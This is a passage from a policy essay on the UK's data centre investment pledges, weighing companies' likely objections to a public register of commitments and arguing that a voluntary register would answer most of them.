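A register would make it obvious when a company had not kept its pledge, but it could not force the company to keep it. It also could not show what companies would have spent without the government's help, which is Portes's question.

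Companies would have several objections, some of them good:

- **Confidentiality.** A landowner who learns that a developer needs a particular field will raise the price, and a customer may not want its rivals to know where it is renting computers. Developers raised similar concerns with Ofgem about showing their contracts. Officials could check such documents privately and publish only whether a binding contract exists.
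- **Circular conditions.** A customer may refuse to sign until the developer has power, while the network wants to see a customer before it reserves any. A register could record "none yet" without penalising anyone, which makes this objection much weaker against a register than against Ofgem's tests.
- **Legal risk.** A company that publishes a yearly spending plan may worry that investors will sue if it changes its mind. It could give a range, and say what the plan depends on.
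- **Unfairness to new companies.** A published record of kept and broken promises would favour firms with a long history in Britain. Ofgem rejected a test of developers' track records partly for this reason.
- **Deterring investment.** Developers may take their money to countries that ask fewer questions. Lawyers have made a related complaint about the covenant, according to Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions*, arguing that unclear conditions could complicate developers' decisions.

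The last objection would be serious if the register were compulsory for every data centre, but the government could make it voluntary and refuse to quote any sum that a company had not entered. A company that valued its privacy could still build in Britain with the same planning permission and grid connection. The only difference would be that ministers would not mention its investment in speeches.
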